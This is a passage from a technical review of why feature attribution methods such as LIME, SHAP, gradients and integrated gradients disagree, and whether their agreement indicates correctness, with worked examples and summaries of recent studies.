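Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the *neighbourhood*, the distribution of changes that the method uses, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ after the change. The scores are the weights of the best $g$. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in what $g$ has to match.

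| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input with vanishingly small noise | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Input with larger noise | Gradient |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Input with larger noise | Output |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled down very slightly | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | Random features missing, favouring variants close to the original | Output |
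| KernelSHAP | Random features missing, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Leaving a word out | One feature missing at a time | Output |

For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the gradient of 0.034 approximates the effect of a small change in $x$, while the integrated-gradients score of 0.993 approximates the effect of lowering $x$ to zero. Lowering $x$ by 0.01 reduces the output by about 0.0003, as the gradient predicts. A line with slope 0.993 would predict a fall of 0.01, about thirty times too much. Lowering $x$ to zero reduces the output by 0.993, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.034.

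Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least the distance between $f$ and the closest linear model. They prove this by finding an input that the explanation gets wrong and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem therefore rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but it does not show that the explanation fails in a neighbourhood that matters in practice. If $f$ is linear, the distance is zero and the theorem does not rule out an explanation that is best everywhere.

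The choice of neighbourhood also affects benchmarks. In tests on two tabular datasets, Han and colleagues altered the features with the lowest scores and measured how little the output changed. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A removal test on text resembles setting features to zero, so it favours methods that already work by removing words.

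DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation do not fit this framework, so differences in neighbourhood cannot account for every disagreement.

### Deciding when a disagreement is substantive

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for disagreements. It checks the output and features first, then the references and definitions of absence, and then the approximation errors. For words A and B, the check stops at the references because they differ, so the reversed order is not evidence of a fault. Sarpong and Commey contrast such cases with a method that gives different rankings on repeated runs with the same settings, which does show that the method is unstable.

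Some correlations that Neely and colleagues report are harder to dismiss. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, and Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the reference wherever a method needed one. Two accurate approximations should therefore rank the words almost identically. On SST-2, the $\tau$ between their rankings was 0.81 for the LSTM but 0.04 for DistilBERT, so at least one method probably approximated the values poorly for DistilBERT. Comparing each with a calculation of the Shapley values that uses much more compute could show which one did. Software faults, such as the error that Lee and colleagues found in Captum's DeepLIFT, can also cause this kind of disagreement.

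Exact methods can also disagree because they divide credit differently between words that interact, which the three checks do not cover. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "good", −1 for "not good", and 0 for "not" or an empty text. Removing "good" from "not good" raises the output from −1 to 0, so a method that removes words gives "good" a score of −1. A method that adds words to an empty text gives it +1, because adding "good" raises the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value averages the two scores and gives 0. The scores differ, even in sign, although all three calculations are exact and use the same output, reference and definition of absence.

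### Separating interaction from dependence

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of disagreement, interactions between features and dependence between features. It covers methods that measure a feature's effect by removing other features. If two such methods fill in the removed features in the same way, their scores differ only by a weighted sum of interaction effects. If they divide interactions in the same way, their scores differ only because of how they fill in the removed features.

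A method can replace removed features with random values from the data, or only with values that are realistic given the remaining features. Suppose "free" and "shipping" appear together in half of all ads and never appear separately, and a classifier outputs 1 if "free" is present and 0 otherwise. For an ad with both words, Shapley values with random replacements give "free" 0.5 and "shipping" 0. With realistic replacements, each word gets 0.25, because an ad that contains "shipping" must also contain "free". The classifier has no interactions between words, so the disagreement is entirely due to the dependence between "free" and "shipping" in the data.

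GRANITE reduces disagreement by dividing the data into regions and explaining the model within each. In the "not good" example, one region would contain the texts with "not". Within it, adding "good" always changes the output from 0 to −1, so all three methods give "good" a score of −1. The algorithm looks for these regions by repeatedly choosing the split that most reduces the difference between two explanations.

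Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with ten features and three kinds of model. The table shows the remaining disagreement as a percentage of the disagreement without any split. Each range covers the three models and two pairs of explanation methods.

| Cause of disagreement | After one level of splits | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 26–42% | 10–16% | 3–6% |
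| Dependence | 21–37% | 6–18% | 2–16% |

Much of the interaction was easy to locate. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so separating the two kinds of day makes the effect of the hour much more consistent.

This is good evidence that interaction and dependence between features cause disagreement on tabular data, but Herbinger and colleagues did not test text. Three levels of splits produce at most eight regions, which may be enough for ten features. A vocabulary of thousands of words has many more possible interactions, so separating them might take too many regions to read or leave too few texts in each.

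### Cut-offs and phrases

Part of the measured disagreement comes from how the methods are compared, including the choice of $k$. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compares six methods on e-SNLI sentence pairs classified by DistilBERT. Its score is the share of methods that selected a word, averaged over all words selected by at least one method. For two methods, the score is 0.5 if they share no words and 1 if they select the same ones. On the invented review, methods P and Q score 1 with $k = 2$ but 0.75 with $k = 3$, because P's third word is "film" and Q's is "a".

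Kamp and colleagues let $k$, the number of words selected, vary with the text and the method. They select a word if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and the average for the text. This gave an average of 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators had marked about four.

The reported improvements over a fixed $k$ were small. For gradient times input, they were 0.10 at $k = 1$, 0.02 at $k = 4$ and 0.01 at $k = 5$. For integrated gradients, they never exceeded 0.04. Neither method showed any improvement above $k = 5$. A poor choice of $k$ can therefore exaggerate disagreement, but most of the disagreement remains after correcting it.

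Methods may also choose different words from the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, examined 1,963 phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "a lady", that several methods had picked out. The gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and gradient times input selected the determiner in 899 of those. A comparison of single words can count this as disagreement even though both methods point to the same phrase.

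When Kamp and colleagues counted a phrase as selected if any of its words was selected, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Phrases are easier to agree on by chance, so they also calculated the agreement expected from random selections, which was 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases. The margin over chance therefore grew from 0.07 to 0.12.

Those chance levels assume four selected words per text, but the variable $k$ is often larger. Kamp and colleagues also compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, which keeps the variable $k$. Averaged over the six methods, agreement with the shuffled copies was about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The margin over this baseline is about 0.03 in both cases, so most of the apparent gain from comparing phrases arises because phrases are easier to match.

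Integrated gradients agreed with its own shuffled scores at least as well as with any other method, for both words and phrases. Kamp and colleagues then changed the cut-off to the average of only the positive scores, which lowered the average number of selected words to between 3.3 and 4.6. With this cut-off, every method beat its shuffled scores.

Comparing phrases also obscures which word within a phrase a method chose, and how much this matters depends on the task. Whether a method chooses "a" or "lady" makes little difference to someone reading an explanation of a sentence pair. In a film review, however, treating "not" and "good" as interchangeable parts of one phrase would hide whether a method had found the word that reversed the sentiment.

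## Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Suppose a text has 20 words, one of which mattered most to the classifier, and two attribution methods each find that word with probability 0.6. If both methods choose the same word, the probability that it is the right one is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{P(\text{both right})}{P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both choose the same wrong word})}.$$

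If the methods err independently, both are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16. If each error is equally likely to fall on any of the other 19 words, the methods choose the same wrong word with probability $0.16/19$, or about 0.008. The table compares this case with two others.

| How the methods err | How often they agree | Probability that the shared answer is right |
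|---|---|---|
| Independently, on any of the other words | 37% | 0.98 |
| Independently, but always on the same wrong word | 52% | 0.69 |
| Always together, on the same wrong word | 100% | 0.60 |

If two methods are each right with probability 0.6 and always make the same errors, they agree on every text, and their shared answer is still right with probability 0.6. Agreement can even make an answer less likely to be right. If two methods are each right with probability 0.4, independently of each other, and every error falls on the first word of the text, an answer they share is right with probability $0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31$, which is lower than 0.4.

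If two methods are used to answer the same question, and it has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong whenever they differ. Two methods that differ on 63% of texts therefore have an average error rate of at least 31.5%. Agreement doesn't set a similar minimum, because both methods can make the same mistake. To find out how often that happens, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, such as known-cue tests.

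### Whether the outlier is wrong

If attribution methods mostly err independently, it is reasonable to suspect the one that differs most from the rest. Kamp, Bakker and Blok tested this idea in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They made three datasets of 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled every sequence at random so that classifiers had nothing to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and the more recent ModernBERT on each dataset with ten random seeds, and recorded which token each of six attribution methods scored highest.

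With random sequences and labels, an unbiased method should choose each of the 20 positions about equally often. Kamp, Bakker and Blok measured bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distribution of a method's choices and an even spread, where 0 means the two are identical. They used the same distance to compare each method with the other five.

The method furthest from the others also had the most position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset. That method was the plain gradient in five of the six. For token type, the furthest method was the most biased in four of the six combinations. The table gives the position results for the strings of full stops and commas.

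| Method | BERT: bias | BERT: distance from other methods | ModernBERT: bias | ModernBERT: distance from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

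A user who rejected the method furthest from the others would have rejected the most biased one. But for both models, the second furthest method was the least biased (integrated gradients for BERT and LIME for ModernBERT).

The triangle inequality explains part of the result. If every other method is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the even spread, a method's average distance from them can differ from its own bias (its distance from the even spread) by at most $\varepsilon$. So when most methods are nearly unbiased, an outlier must be biased. But if most methods shared a bias, the outlier could be the only sound one. We cannot determine from the experiment which situation is more common.

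Kamp, Bakker and Blok also trained classifiers that recognized causal statements almost perfectly. Each causal text contained three causal sentences, and the dataset included all six orders of each trio. On these texts, the method furthest from the others was again the most biased for both models. BERT's attributions also leaned slightly towards the last sentence. Comparing methods cannot show whether a shared lean like this is an error or an accurate description of what BERT relied on.

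Removal tests did not identify the biased methods when the labels were random. On sequences of unique punctuation marks, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method. The classifiers had learned nothing useful, so the average probability of the label hardly changed, no matter which tokens were removed.

### Methods that share a formula

Methods with similar formulas are likely to share errors. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed compared three methods on sparse autoencoder features inside GPT-2, rather than on words. They trained a small neural network on 116 of these features to predict the sentiment of SST-2 extracts, and used each method to score how important each feature was to the network.

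The rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between gradient times input and SHAP. Both gradient methods multiply a gradient by the input's difference from the same reference, so some of their agreement comes from their similar formulas.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The size of the effect correlated at 0.28 with the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients, and at 0.20 with those from gradient times input. None of the methods significantly predicted the direction of the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness to causal effects. However, the attributions explained the small network while the interventions tested GPT-2,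 so the scores could be accurate for the network and still predict little about GPT-2.

In a simpler version of the experiment, a linear classifier replaces the small network, and the three methods give identical scores by algebra. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a short statement of sentiment to neutral sentences, or deleted the only sentiment word from others, and checked whether the scores ranked the changed features above randomly chosen ones. Although the methods agreed perfectly in both cases, their scores passed this check 79% of the time for additions but only 51% for deletions, where chance is 50%.

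### Agreement on a misleading answer

Methods can also agree because they share mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two such properties. A method is *complete* if its scores for an input sum to the difference between the model's output on that input and the model's average output on the reference inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

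Attribution methods can agree and still mislead, as two models with a single feature show. Let the reference be $x' = 0$ and the input $x = 1$. The first model's output equals $x$. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ in both models, so SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly. But a small increase in $x$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The gradient is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second, so it gives the correct direction for both. Siding with the majority on the second model would mean rejecting the only method of the three that correctly predicts the effect of a small change.

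The general result rests on these assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value.
- At least some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include many piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the scores from a complete and linear method is guaranteed to beat random guessing at determining whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. The guarantee would have to hold for every model in the class, so the scores may still be informative about a particular trained network.

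The proof is also limited in how it applies to text. Embeddings vary continuously, but a word is either present or absent, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend only to discrete features with more than a few values. Attributions can still fail in a similar way to reflect the effect of deleting a word. In the earlier "not good" example, the Shapley value of "good" was zero, although deleting the word raised the output from −1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To measure the effect of deleting a word, one would delete it and read the new output.

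### Training a model to produce agreement

Developers can raise agreement without changing any attribution method. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on three tabular datasets both to predict the label and to make the gradient's scores correlate with those of integrated gradients. They measured agreement as the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

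On housing data, agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell somewhat, by less than two percentage points in an example on electricity data, but the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

The new training could have raised agreement by making the scores less meaningful. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five 11.8% of the time with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training. For SmoothGrad on banking data, the figure fell from 43.1% to below 1%. The scores therefore did not become arbitrary, and some may have become more accurate.

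The new training also made the networks more nearly linear, which would increase agreement because many attribution formulas give the same result for linear models. But linearity alone was not enough, since penalizing large weights made the networks about as close to linear and hardly changed agreement.

The higher agreement is a property of the new networks, so it cannot show which method was right about the originals. It would also be poor evidence of correctness for an auditor, since a developer can train a network directly to increase it.

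### Agreement between models

Besides comparing several methods on one model, researchers can apply one method to several models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) did this with SHAP on 24 tabular datasets, two of them built from word counts. Its main comparison used logistic regression and four kinds of decision-tree ensemble, and included only cases where all five models predicted the same label.

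The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. Over a third of all comparisons had a correlation below 0.5. On one of the word-count datasets, which had 856 features, 61% did.

Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations between models to measure how stable an explanation is. When the average for four models was above 0.7, their explanation agreed with that of a fifth model 89.2% of the time. When it was below 0.5, they agreed 34.1% of the time. The thresholds came from the same datasets as these results, and Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without statistical guarantees. Four of the five models were tree ensembles, so the model being compared with the other four was often similar to most of them.

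Even perfect agreement would show that attributions are stable, not that they are correct. In data on criminal defendants, one tree model gave most weight to prior convictions, while logistic regression gave most to age. Both attributions can be faithful because they describe different models. Conversely, faithful attributions for several classifiers that identify atheist newsgroup posts could all highlight the header word "Posting", which is unrelated to atheists' writing.

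*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, November 2026) compared classifiers of emails from the energy company Enron. The classifiers made largely the same predictions, but how much they agreed on the most important words varied by label. For one label, logistic regression, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier all ranked the same word first. For another, the 20 most important words for logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier had no overlap. That is close to chance, since two random lists of 20 from the 1,001 available words would share 0.4 words on average.

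White found that classifiers tended to agree more when a single word dominated a label. This could help an analyst judge whether a lexicon would stay much the same with a different classifier. But each type of classifier had its own way of measuring importance, so some of the disagreement may come from the attribution method rather than the classifier.

### Language models that explain themselves

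A language model can also score the words itself, and its scores can be compared with an attribution method's. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews, report its confidence, and give every word a score from −1 to 1. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from leaving a word out.

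When ChatGPT gave its prediction before its explanation, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for the self-explanations, 0.27 for LIME and 0.20 for leaving a word out. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.22, 0.20 and 0.23. Despite these similar scores, every pair of methods disagreed strongly.

Huang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The tests may be too coarse to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all the explanations may be mediocre and a much better one may exist. The first reason has some support, since ChatGPT's reported confidence often stayed the same when one word was removed. The self-explanations were also coarse. Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 5.7 different scores per sentence, or 2.7 when it explained before predicting. Many words therefore tied, which makes any complete ranking partly arbitrary.

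Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (June 2026) found a clearer difference in quality with newer models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude-4.6. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, they asked three language models whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as the same camera. Across ten datasets, the self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, while established attribution methods did significantly better but needed much more computation. However, the faithfulness test masks features, so it may favour methods that also alter the input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests do not suit self-explanations at all, partly because a language model's output can vary from run to run.

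*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) measures how closely LLMs' self-explanations match SHAP values on financial data. A mismatch could come from an error in either one. A match is also weak evidence of correctness if the model has learned to imitate an attribution method. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations built from the word that an attribution method scored highest, so any error in that method could carry over into the self-explanations.

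Teofili and colleagues instead use self-explanations as a starting point. Their method, Ellmer, collects the features a model names under three prompts, then changes those features in the records to see whether the prediction flips. Its explanations were similar in quality to those from the established methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost.
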